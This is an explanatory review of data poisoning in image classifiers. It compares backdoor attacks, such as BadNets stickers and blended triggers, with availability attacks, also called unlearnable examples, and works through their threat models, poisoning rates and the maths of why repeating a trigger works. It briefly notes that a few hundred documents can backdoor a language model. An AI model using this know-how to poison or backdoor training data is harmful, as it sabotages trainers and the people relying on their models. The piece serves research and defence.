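# Backdoor data poisoning and availability attacks: how their perturbations and threat models differ

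## What are backdoor poisoning and availability attacks?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Backdoor attacks and availability attacks are two forms of it. A backdoor attack leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it give an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An availability attack uses no trigger and makes the model inaccurate on ordinary inputs.

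Poisoning is possible because the people who train models rarely produce all of their data themselves. Many organisations lack the time and money to collect and label data under controlled conditions, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), so they take data from the internet or from outside vendors. An outsider can then put corrupted files on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues describe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Some of these outsiders are saboteurs, while others object to the scraping and alter their own photographs before posting them so that a model will learn nothing useful from them. Below, "poisoner" covers both groups, and "trainer" means the party that collects the data and trains a model on it.

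### How an image classifier learns

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Each sample is an image x with a label y, which names the image's class. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The trainer divides the samples into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, held back to check the result.

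The model, written f_θ, turns an image into a probability for each class. The symbol θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A loss function ℓ compares the model's output with the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a dog, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives "dog" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training is a search for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the n training samples:

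$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased. The training program uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for each batch of samples and goes through the whole training set many times. Once the loss on a sample is close to zero, its gradient is also close to zero, so the sample barely changes the parameters any more.

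A model trained this way can use any feature that lowers the loss, whether that feature is part of what makes a dog a dog or just happens to accompany the label "dog" in the training set. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in clean test data. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2022) gives an example from earlier work, in which models recognise cows by the grass behind them and fail when the grass is gone.

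The usual measure of success is clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Random guessing scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

### The perturbation and its bound

A poisoner who edits an image replaces x with

$$x' = x + \delta$$

where δ, the perturbation, holds one number for each number in the image. To keep the edit invisible, much of this work limits the largest entry of δ:

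$$\|\delta\|_{\infty}=\max_{j}|\delta_j|\ \le\ \epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\tfrac{8}{255}$$

Colour values normally run from 0 to 255, but researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1, which is why the bound is a fraction. Each value can change by at most eight steps on the original scale, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

Perturbations within 8/255 count as imperceptible mostly by convention. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) took the figure from earlier research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly at test time to fool a finished model. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) adopts the same figure and cites Huang and colleagues for it. In practice, "imperceptible" therefore often means "within the bound", which is a weaker claim than "nobody could see it in this particular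 picture". Not every method uses this bound. For the perturbations they synthesise themselves, Yu and colleagues limit the root-mean-square change to 6/255, so single values can change by more than that if others change by less. One method that Liu and colleagues compare with their own, which runs images through random filters, originally had no fixed limit.

Even with a cap on the largest change, all 3,072 values can shift at once, each in its own direction, and the pattern of shifts can carry plenty of information that a network will detect but a person won't. The classic backdoor trigger, a small patch pasted into the picture, instead overwrites a few pixels completely and leaves nearly all of the image alone. Changing a dark brown pixel to pure yellow shifts its red and green values by about 200 steps, far more than the cap allows.

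The formula x' = x + δ also covers a pasted patch. Here δ is the difference between the patch and the pixels it replaces, so δ varies from picture to picture even though the trigger stays the same. When people say that a patch backdoor reuses one perturbation, they mean that it reuses the pattern.

### One photograph, two attacks

Take a photograph of a dog that is about to enter the training set of a classifier with "dog" and "parrot" among its classes.

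In the simplest kind of backdoor attack, the poisoner pastes a yellow sticker into a photograph of a dog and changes its label to "parrot", then does the same to a small percentage of the other training images (the example follows Cinà and colleagues). The sticker is the one feature these images share, so relying on it lowers the model's loss on them. The model still learns what dogs and parrots look like from the untouched images. At test time, it classifies a clean photograph of a dog as "dog", but classifies the same photograph with a yellow sticker as "parrot". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the first attack of this kind to the 2017 paper BadNets, which made traffic-sign classifiers read stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed limits.

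A trainer who checks this model on clean test images will find nothing wrong. The poisoner's success shows up only in the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the output the poisoner chose. The attack also requires someone to present the trigger to the finished model, so NIST lists control over both training and test data among the capabilities that a backdoor poisoner must have.

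Suppose the dog's owner wants to keep the photograph out of other people's models. Before uploading it, the owner computes a perturbation within the 8/255 bound, typically using a surrogate model, a network that the owner trains in place of the trainer's unknown one. The owner again uses the gradient of the loss, but takes it with respect to the pixels, to find small changes that would move the loss in the desired direction. The label stays "dog", and the uploaded picture still looks like the original. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which selfies must remain good enough for a social-media profile. They also assume that the owner cannot change the picture after uploading it.

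The trainer scrapes the photograph along with many others that their owners have perturbed, and trains as usual. The training loss falls because the model learns to associate the labels with the perturbations more easily than with the dogs. When the trainer then tests the model on a clean photograph of a dog, it does little better than guessing. The owner does nothing at test time, since the damage is already in the model's parameters. When Huang and colleagues perturbed every training image in CIFAR-10 in this way, the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. Liu and colleagues report a fall from 92.11% to 12.77% for the same network and dataset, with perturbations that took less than a minute to compute on a graphics processor.

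Those figures come from tests on clean photographs from outside the treated set, where the model fails because the shortcut is missing. If the trainer had drawn the test set from the same treated pictures, the model would probably have scored well, because the shortcut would have been there too.

Poisoning a single photograph has almost no effect in either attack, and the share of the training data that the attacker must poison is very different for the two.

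### The names

Availability attacks go by at least five names. Liu and colleagues list unlearnable examples, availability attacks, perturbative availability poisons, generalization attacks and delusive attacks, and treat them as one family. This grouping seems right. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) define a delusive attack as one that slightly perturbs correctly labelled training examples to raise the error on clean data, and Huang and colleagues study the same problem under the name unlearnable examples. Usage is still mixed. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) uses both "data availability attack" and "unlearnable perturbation" for the same thing, while *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) presents unlearnable examples as a technique for protecting privacy.

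Papers differ in whether they treat the poisoner as an attacker or a defender. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, distinguish unlearnable data from availability poisoning by intent, since the first is meant to protect data and the second to sabotage training. The distinction matters ethically and perhaps legally, but it doesn't change the perturbation δ, and a trainer who finds δ in an image cannot infer the motive from it. It also makes the terminology inconsistent. Tao and colleagues call the person who perturbs the data the "attacker" and the person who trains on it the "defender", while Huang and colleagues use "defender" for the person who perturbs it. Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, call the data owner the attacker and the trainer the victim. The terms "poisoner" and "trainer" avoid this confusion, and "unlearnable examples" is best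 reserved for data that an owner has perturbed to protect it.

"Indiscriminate poisoning" is a wider term. Cinà and colleagues use it for any tampering with training data that lowers accuracy on test samples in general, such as swapping the labels "dog" and "parrot". Some researchers use "availability attack" just as widely. NIST includes label flipping, as well as an early attack on spam filters in which the poisoners sent spam full of words from legitimate email, so that the filter began to reject legitimate messages. Yu and Sakuma distinguish the two terms. In their usage, indiscriminate poisoning may add samples or use unrestricted noise, whereas an availability attack may only add imperceptible perturbations to existing samples. Yu and colleagues make the same restriction in a footnote, which says that they study clean-label availability attacks and that others inject malicious samples.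 From here on, "availability attack" means perturbing existing samples imperceptibly without changing their labels.

"Clean-label" has two slightly different meanings. NIST uses it for attacks in which the poisoner controls the training examples but not their labels. Goldblum and colleagues use it for poisoned images that look like the originals, so that their labels look correct. A perturbation within the 8/255 bound meets both definitions, but a photograph of a parrot with a yellow sticker and the true label "parrot" meets only NIST's, because the sticker is visible. Clean-label backdoor attacks exist, though NIST notes that they usually need more poisoned samples than attacks that change the labels. The clean-label property therefore does not distinguish backdoors from availability attacks. It makes both harder to detect because, as Tao and colleagues observe of delusive attacks, the perturbed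 examples stay harmful even after experts have checked every label.

### The comparison that Yu and colleagues draw

In their review of related work, Yu and colleagues name two major differences between the perturbations of the two attacks. First, "the perturbations of availability attacks are imperceptible", which implies that backdoor triggers are not, or need not be. Second, in what they call "advanced" availability attacks, each sample gets its own perturbation, whereas in a backdoor attack the poisoner puts the same trigger on many samples.

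Yu and colleagues' claim is about "advanced" availability attacks, though an availability attack can also reuse one perturbation across many images. Huang and colleagues had already built availability perturbations in two forms. In the per-sample form, each image gets its own perturbation, x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ. In the class-wise form, all images with the same label yᵢ share one δ, so a dataset with ten classes needs only ten perturbations.

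They also say that different perturbations for different samples are preferable in an availability attack because "the data are probably crowdsourced", that is, collected from many separate people. Otherwise, the trainer could remove the perturbation from all related samples "if any of the poisoned images are leaked". They give no experiment or citation for this, and all three statements, on visibility, reuse and leaks, are best treated as claims to test.

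The claim about leaks makes sense only if a clean original leaks, because the trainer already has every poisoned image the owners uploaded. The trainer can then subtract the clean image x from its poisoned version x′ to get the perturbation, δ = x′ − x, and subtract the same δ from every other image that carries it. If no other image does, the trainer recovers only the original that leaked.

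## What does each attacker want, and how much of the data must they control?

Both kinds of attacker can change the data, but the trainer runs the training, and the resulting parameters are whatever fits the poisoned data best. The two attackers want the trained model to behave differently on ordinary images. Most other differences between the attacks, including how much data each one needs, follow from that.

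### The two objectives

Write D′ for the poisoned training set and ŷ(x) for the class to which a model trained on D′ gives the highest probability. A backdoor poisoner also chooses a target class t, such as "parrot", and a way T of applying the trigger, so that T(x) is the image x with the sticker on it. The poisoner's problem is then

$$\max_{D'}\ \Pr\big[\hat y(T(x))=t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[\hat y(x)=y\big]\ \ge\ a-\tau$$

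The first probability is the attack success rate, and the second is clean test accuracy. Here a is the accuracy the model would have reached on clean data, and τ is a drop too small for the trainer to notice.

An availability poisoner wants the loss on clean images to be as high as possible:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^{*}}(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big),\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

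The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over clean images like those the model will be used on. Yu and Sakuma state the problem in essentially this form, as do Yu and colleagues. The problem contains one optimisation inside another, so the poisoner would have to train a network to score a single candidate set of perturbations exactly. Yu and colleagues call this intractable for deep networks, and practical methods rely on substitutes that need less computation. The simplest backdoor poisoner doesn't optimise anything, but picks a sticker and measures the two rates afterwards.

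A backdoor attacker needs the model to stay accurate on clean test data, while an availability attacker needs that accuracy to be low. Huang and colleagues reject backdoors as a way to protect data because a company that scrapes backdoored photographs still gets a model that works.

### The threat models side by side

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

| | Backdoor attack | Availability attack |
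|---|---|---|
| Goal | The poisoner's chosen output on triggered inputs, normal accuracy on all others | Low accuracy on clean inputs |
| Control of labels | Many attacks change them; clean-label attacks do not | None; the labels stay correct |
| Share of the training data | Usually under 10% | Nearly all of it to ruin the whole model; all of one class to ruin that class |
| Knowledge of the trainer's model | None for some attacks; others exploit a particular architecture | None; many methods use a surrogate model instead |
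| Access at test time | Someone must present the trigger | None |
| What must stay hidden, and from whom | The backdoor, from a trainer who tests the model; the altered samples, from a trainer who inspects the data | The perturbation, from people who look at the pictures, and from the trainer until training is over |

The figure of 10% comes from a comparison of poisoning types by Yu and Sakuma. The answer on knowledge is split because Goldblum and colleagues divide backdoor attacks into model-agnostic ones and ones built for a specific architecture. For availability attacks, Huang and colleagues assume an owner who fully controls their own images but cannot see the rest of the training set or interfere with training.

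A backdoor poisoner has to hide the attack even after it has succeeded, because a trainer who discovers the backdoor won't deploy the model. An availability poisoner can't hide success, because anyone who tests the model on a few clean photographs will see that it has failed. Yu and Sakuma tried such a test as a countermeasure to their own attack. Their trainer collects data from several sources, trains a separate model on each, and drops any source whose model does badly on clean images. This caught the poisoned source every time. They point out that the owner has still hampered the data's use, because the trainer discards it. That counts as success for an owner who wants their photographs kept out of models, but not for a saboteur who wants to damage the trainer's model.

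Protecting data also reverses the usual roles, so the "adversarial learner" in Yu and colleagues' claim about leaks is the trainer. A backdoor poisoner acts again after training, but a data owner can act only once, by uploading the data. The trainer can then keep the files indefinitely and try any cleaning method on them, including ones invented after the owner chose the perturbation.

### What this means for the perturbation

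A backdoor poisoner must be able to add the trigger to images that did not exist when they poisoned the data. To fool a traffic-sign classifier next year, they need a trigger they can add to next year's stop signs. The trigger could be a fixed pattern, like the sticker, or a rule that computes a pattern for any new image. If they gave each training image its own unrelated perturbation, they would have nothing to apply at test time.

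An availability poisoner never has to reproduce a perturbation, so the perturbations can differ from image to image, although the objective does not require this.

An availability poisoner has to keep the pictures usable, which is difficult when so many are altered. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A backdoor poisoner who alters 1% of them changes only 500, and may get away with visible stickers if nobody checks those images. An availability poisoner may have to alter all 50,000. If the pictures are people's own photographs, they were posted to be seen, so somebody will look at every one.

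### When only some of the images are perturbed

Researchers usually report results for availability attacks with every training image perturbed. This is realistic when a company releases its own dataset, but not when a scraper collects photographs from thousands of people, most of whom have perturbed nothing.

Huang et al. and Yu et al. both tested mixtures of clean and perturbed images, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. For each mixture, they trained one model on all the images and another on only the clean images to see what the perturbed images contributed. The figures show percentage accuracy on clean test images. Huang et al.'s figures are for per-sample perturbations, and Yu et al.'s are for perturbations synthesised without a surrogate model.

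| Share perturbed | Huang and colleagues: all images | Huang and colleagues: clean images only | Yu and colleagues: all images | Yu and colleagues: clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.56 | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 89.77 | – | – |
| 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| 90% | – | – | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| 100% | 19.93 | – | 13.5 | – |

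An availability attack must perturb nearly all of the training data to make the whole model fail. Yu and colleagues' model still reached 85.7% accuracy with 90% of the images perturbed, but only 13.5% with all of them perturbed. A trainer with 5,000 clean images out of 50,000 can therefore still get a usable classifier.

An availability attack works much better when it aims only to make the owner's own images useless to the trainer. In Huang and colleagues' 80% mixture, adding 40,000 perturbed images to the 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy by 2.55 points. Clean versions of the same 40,000 images would have raised it by 10.65 points, to 94.95%. The perturbed images therefore gave about a quarter of the gain that clean ones would have, so the frequent summary that "the protected data add nothing" is a little too strong. In the 60% mixture they gave about two fifths of the gain, though clean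 versions would have added only five points there.

Single cells in this table deserve little weight. The two groups' clean-only baselines at 80% are 84.30 and 86.5, although the two experiments should be much the same. That 2.2-point difference is nearly as large as the contribution the comparison is supposed to measure.

Yu and Sakuma offer a hypothesis about why a few clean images do so much. When the training set is a mixture, the trainer solves

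$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{\text{perturbed}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The first sum is the loss on clean images, which the poisoner wants to be high but the trainer now directly minimizes. A shortcut perturbation cannot lower the loss on an image that doesn't contain it, so the model has to learn what dogs look like to fit the clean dog images.

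### One class, one face

This reasoning suggests that an owner who perturbs every example of a single class should succeed, because the trainer then has no clean examples of that class. Huang and colleagues tested this on the bird class in CIFAR-10, which makes up a tenth of the training set. The model misclassified most clean test images of birds, and with class-wise perturbations it misclassified almost all of them. It still recognised the other nine classes and rarely mistook anything else for a bird.

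Yu and colleagues repeated the test with one, three and five perturbed classes. Their synthetic perturbations left accuracy between 0.6% and 2.9% on the perturbed classes and between 93.2% and 94.7% on the clean ones. Even 2.9% is well below the 10% expected from random guessing. Presumably the model has learned to answer "bird" only when the perturbation is present, so it almost never gives that answer for a clean photograph. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same one-sided pattern with a newer method.

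The effect of an availability attack depends more on the share of a class it perturbs than on the share of the dataset. Perturbing a random 20% of CIFAR-10 barely changes the model's accuracy, but perturbing all the bird images, which make up 10% of the dataset, leaves the model unable to recognize birds.

In face recognition each person is a class, so this is the case an individual would care about. Huang and colleagues used WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people. They perturbed all the training photographs of 50 people, about 0.5% of the total, and computed the perturbations using photographs of 100 other people from a separate dataset. The trained model recognised clean photographs of the 50 protected people about 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. In the same setting, Yu and colleagues got 13.6% for the protected people and more than 80% for everyone else,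 without the extra photographs.

The owner doesn't need to know what other data the trainer will collect. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations for the ships in CIFAR-10 using only that dataset, then added the perturbed ships to CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The finished model could not recognise clean ships. Its accuracy on them had reached 60% earlier in training, which they suspect is because ships share features with other classes in CIFAR-100. A trainer who stopped at that point would have had a model that could still recognise many clean ships.

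The face result depends in part on every photograph of the person in the training set carrying a perturbation. This is hard to achieve outside the laboratory, because few people control every picture of themselves that their friends and employers have posted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if a person can perturb only some of their photographs, those photographs won't contribute to training, but the model can still learn the face from the rest.

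The other condition is that the trainer builds a model that picks from a fixed list of people. A face-verification system instead converts each of two photographs into a list of numbers, called features, and decides from how similar the two lists are whether the photographs show the same person. Huang and colleagues found that verification still worked well on the 50 protected people, though somewhat less well than on others, because the model had learned how to compare faces from the remaining 10,525 people. To defeat it, they had to perturb all of WebFace, which lowered the system's score from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Against this kind of system, an individual's protection depends on nearly everyone else perturbing their photographs too.

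### Attacks designed for partial control

Yu and Sakuma try to make the whole model fail when the poisoner, here the data's owner, controls only part of the data. In their parameter matching attack, the owner first trains a deliberately bad model on a mixture of clean images and images with random wrong labels. The owner then adjusts the perturbations so that a model trained on perturbed images with correct labels, plus some clean ones, ends up with parameters close to those of the bad model. The owner doesn't know which clean images the trainer will use, so they use other images of the same kind instead.

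On CIFAR-10, this reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from about 94% to 72.0% with 40% of the images perturbed, and to 60.2% with 80%. At 80%, seven earlier methods left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8%. If the clean fifth alone would give roughly the 84.30% that Huang and colleagues report, the perturbed images in the 80% mixture lowered accuracy, and the trainer would have done better to delete them. Yu and Sakuma do not report accuracy on the clean fifth alone for their own set-up, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

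These results require perturbations that are easier to see. The bound is 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 95 to 145. Yu and Sakuma still describe the perturbations as imperceptible, but they far exceed the field's usual limit. At 8/255, the attack left accuracy at 90.9% even with 80% of the images perturbed. Larger perturbations don't fully explain the results, since Yu and Sakuma gave six of the seven earlier methods the same 25/255 bound and those methods still failed.

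Yu and Sakuma argue that it is reasonable to require the owner's data to make up 40% of the training data. To dilute it below that share, a trainer would need at least one and a half times as much clean data from elsewhere, and a trainer with that much could do without the owner's data. This argument is good for the owner of a large dataset but weak for someone with a few hundred photographs in a scrape of millions.

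Two papers from 2026 kept the 8/255 bound and did not get past the limit. Cai and colleagues report 9.41% accuracy with all of CIFAR-10 perturbed and 84.66% with 80% perturbed, against 84.30% for the clean images alone. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that the perturbed images are worth almost nothing to the trainer. But Cai and colleagues probably took their clean-only figures from the earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, because the two sets match to the second decimal at every share both papers test, as do the figures for Huang and colleagues' class-wise method. If so, the gap of 0.36 points compares models trained in two different laboratories and is too small to mean much.

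*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the trainer instead. Its trainer starts with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trains it further on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images. This is common practice, and it makes the older methods much less effective. With every image perturbed, Huang and colleagues' method holds a network trained from scratch below 20% accuracy, but the pretrained network reached 61.82%. With 80% of the images perturbed, the pretrained network reached 80.52%, compared with 73.88% when trained on the clean images alone and 84.10% when all the images were clean. Adding the perturbed images therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that clean versions would have given, so even the more modest aim mostly fails here.

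A pretrained network has already learned from other people's clean data, so the owner never controls everything the model learns from. A method that Li and colleagues designed for pretrained networks did better, reducing accuracy to 14.40% with every image perturbed. In the 80% mixture, the network reached 74.95%, about one point more than with the clean images alone, so the owner's images were nearly useless for training but the model still worked.

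### Why a backdoor needs so little

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that a poisoner alters. Yu and Sakuma give a rate of under 10% for backdoors. This is a rough summary of other people's work, but the rates for backdoors and availability attacks differ so much that the exact figure matters little. In language models, as few as 250 poisoned documents can implant a backdoor.

Clean images don't weaken a backdoor, because none of them carries the sticker and so none contradicts the link between the sticker and "parrot". They also help the poisoner by keeping the model accurate on ordinary inputs, which the attack requires. An availability poisoner is hindered by clean images, since each clean photograph of a dog helps the model learn what dogs look like.

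Faint perturbations with correct labels can do a lot from a small share of the data, as long as the poisoner wants to change very little. In targeted poisoning, a third kind of attack, the poisoner wants the model to misclassify one particular test image, without any trigger. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 900 such attacks on CIFAR-10 with imperceptible perturbations, correct labels and a poisoning rate of 1%, which succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. This result counts against the explanation that availability attacks need more data because their perturbations are faint and their labels correct. However, Xu and colleagues' poisoner has a large advantage over a data owner because it knows the trainer's clean data, architecture and training procedure. They note that targeted attacks become much weaker when the poisoner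 has to rely on surrogate models.

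## How does a shared trigger implant a backdoor?

A backdoor needs few poisoned images because they all link the same trigger to the same label. Researchers have built triggers in several ways, starting with a patch pasted into the corner of an image.

### Stamped triggers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the training set. That corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so the trigger never occurs by accident.

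They ran this attack for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In every case, the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the triggered test images, while its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. In a variant that made the network label every triggered digit as the next digit up, some of its first-layer filters, which scan an image for small local patterns, seemed to detect only the trigger.

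The same method worked on photographs of US traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. With a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, the misclassification rate was 94.2%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a trainer who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

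Gu and colleagues considered a poisoner with more power than one who can only alter data. A customer pays an outside company to train a network, and the company plants the backdoor. The company can also change the training settings, which Gu and colleagues had to do for some of their digit attacks. They report success with triggered images making up 10% of the training set, but they had little reason to look for the minimum. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, later repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 by altering only the training data. They needed about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

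### Blended triggers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker poisoner, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data and can only slip some images into a face-recognition dataset. A dishonest member of the data-collection team could do this. One of their attacks mixes the trigger into the whole picture:

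$$x'=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,t$$

From here on, t is the trigger pattern, which in this attack is an image the same size as x. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. If the poisoned picture is written as x + δ, the perturbation is δ = λ(t − x). It adds the same λt to every picture and slightly fades the picture itself.

Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They blended a pattern into photographs of various people and labelled them all as one target person. They later blended the same pattern into other photographs to test whether the model would identify them as the target. The poisoner can use a different blending weight λ at test time than in training.

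| Pattern | λ in training | λ at test | Success with 115 poisoned images | Success with 577 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty cartoon | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.26% | 92.96% |
| Hello Kitty cartoon | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% | 99.89% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% | 75.02% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% | 99.97% |

In all these runs, the model's accuracy on clean faces stayed above 97%, close to the 97.83% of an unpoisoned model. When Chen and colleagues tried a pattern they had not used in training, it never triggered the backdoor.

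The 115 poisoned images are about 0.02% of the dataset but a much larger share of the target class. The dataset has about 470 images per person on average, so for a typical target, about a fifth of the images with that person's label would be poisoned.

At λ = 0.02 no colour value can change by more than about five steps out of 255, which is within the usual 8/255 bound. So Yu and colleagues' first contrast, that availability perturbations are imperceptible and backdoor triggers are not, does not hold for these training images. The attack works better with a stronger pattern at test time, and at λ = 0.2 the cartoon is visible, like a watermark. The labels are more likely to expose the poisoning, since anyone who compares the faces with the names will find other people labelled with the target's name.

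### What repetition does to the weights

Logistic regression is simple enough that we can work out the effect of repetition by hand. The model has a vector w with one weight for each number in the image. It gives an image x the probability σ(w·x) of belonging to the target class, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). We call w·x the model's response to x. A positive response favours the target class, and a negative one favours the other class.

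Let y be 1 for samples labelled as the target class and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for one sample is (σ(w·x) − y)x. If all weights start at zero, σ(0) is 1/2, and one gradient step of size η over N samples gives

$$w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i-\tfrac12\Big)x_i$$

Each sample labelled as the target class adds half of itself to the weights, and every other sample subtracts half of itself.

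Now suppose that m of the samples carry the same trigger t and the target label. Write uᵢ for sample i without any trigger, so that a poisoned sample is uᵢ + t. The model's response to the trigger alone is then

$$w\cdot t=\frac{\eta\,m\,\|t\|^2}{2N}+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i-\tfrac12\Big)\,u_i\cdot t$$

The second term is zero if the underlying images with the target label overlap with the pattern t as much in total as the others do. This holds exactly for the MNIST pixel, because the pixel is dark in every clean image and each uᵢ·t is zero. It would fail for a green tint in a dataset where one class is frogs. Where it holds, the response is ηm‖t‖²/(2N), which is m times what a single poisoned sample would produce.

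Suppose instead that each poisoned sample has its own perturbation δⱼ, all of the same length and nearly orthogonal, so that the product of any two is close to zero. The response to δⱼ is then

$$w\cdot\delta_j=\frac{\eta}{2N}\Big(\|\delta_j\|^2+\sum_{k\neq j}\delta_k\cdot\delta_j\Big)\approx\frac{\eta\,\|\delta_j\|^2}{2N}$$

Each perturbation gets one sample's worth of response. A new perturbation, orthogonal to all of these, gets almost none.

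Random patterns are nearly orthogonal when images have many pixel values. Two patterns of d values with equal size and random sign typically overlap by about 1/√d of their squared length, or about 1/55 for CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072. If 300 poisoned images share a trigger, the response to it is 300 times one sample's contribution. If each image has its own random pattern instead, the response to each pattern is 1 in the same units, give or take about 0.3, and the response to a new random pattern is 0, give or take about 0.3. This calculation does not cover perturbations that differ but follow a common rule, because they need not be orthogonal in the features the network computes.

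The response also grows with the squared length of the trigger, so an attacker should need fewer copies of a pattern that changes more of the image. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they blended glasses faintly into faces. With 57 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time using medium-sized purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time using large black-framed glasses. They suggest the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face.

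A faint pattern can compensate for its low strength by covering more of the image. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that shifts every value by 8/255 has a squared length of about 3 on the 0-to-1 scale. A three-by-three-pixel patch has the same squared length if it changes each of its 27 values by a third of the full range.

Scaling the trigger t by λ also scales the response to it by λ, so a poisoner can train with a barely visible pattern and attack with a strong one. When Chen and colleagues tested their poisoned models on the patterns alone, with no face underneath, the models always predicted the target.

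The analysis so far covers a single training step of a linear model. At each step, a poisoned sample adds η(1 − p)‖t‖²/N to the trigger's response, where p is the probability the model already gives to that sample's label. At the first step, p is 1/2 for every sample. As the model learns to predict the poisoned samples' labels, p rises toward 1 and the response grows more slowly. This matters a great deal when the labels are correct.

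### A more general analysis

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, ask how well a backdoor with one constant trigger can work once training is over. In their set-up, each sample has probability ρ of receiving the trigger and the target label. Under some conditions on the data and the trigger, they prove that

$$R_{\text{triggered}}\ \le\ \frac{R_{\text{mixture}}}{\rho}+C\Big(\frac{H}{\rho}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

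R is the model's expected error, first on triggered inputs and then on the whole poisoned mixture of data. C and α are constants that depend on the loss function. H measures how far clean data spread in the direction of the trigger. Each of the two classes has some probability that a clean sample lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average, measured along that direction, and H is the larger of these probabilities. The bound for clean inputs is the same with 1 − ρ in place of ρ.

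H is smaller when the trigger is longer, and also when the trigger points in a direction in which clean data hardly vary. Wang and colleagues prove that if the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds at a fixed poisoning rate, given enough samples. The dark corner pixel in MNIST is such a direction. If the data vary in every direction and follow a normal distribution, the squared length of the trigger has to grow with the logarithm of the number of samples.

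In both the theorem and the one-step calculation, the attack improves with more poisoned samples and a longer trigger. The spread H in the theorem plays roughly the same role as the calculation's assumption that clean images cancel along t. The theorem also covers fully trained models and many kinds of data, which the calculation doesn't.

But the bound doesn't show whether repetition is necessary, because it covers only constant triggers. It is also weak at the poisoning rates that real attacks use. At Chen and colleagues' rate of 0.02%, dividing by ρ multiplies the first term by more than 5,000, so the bound probably guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues don't determine when an attack succeeds as ρ shrinks towards zero, but they conjecture that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

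### Backdoors with correct labels

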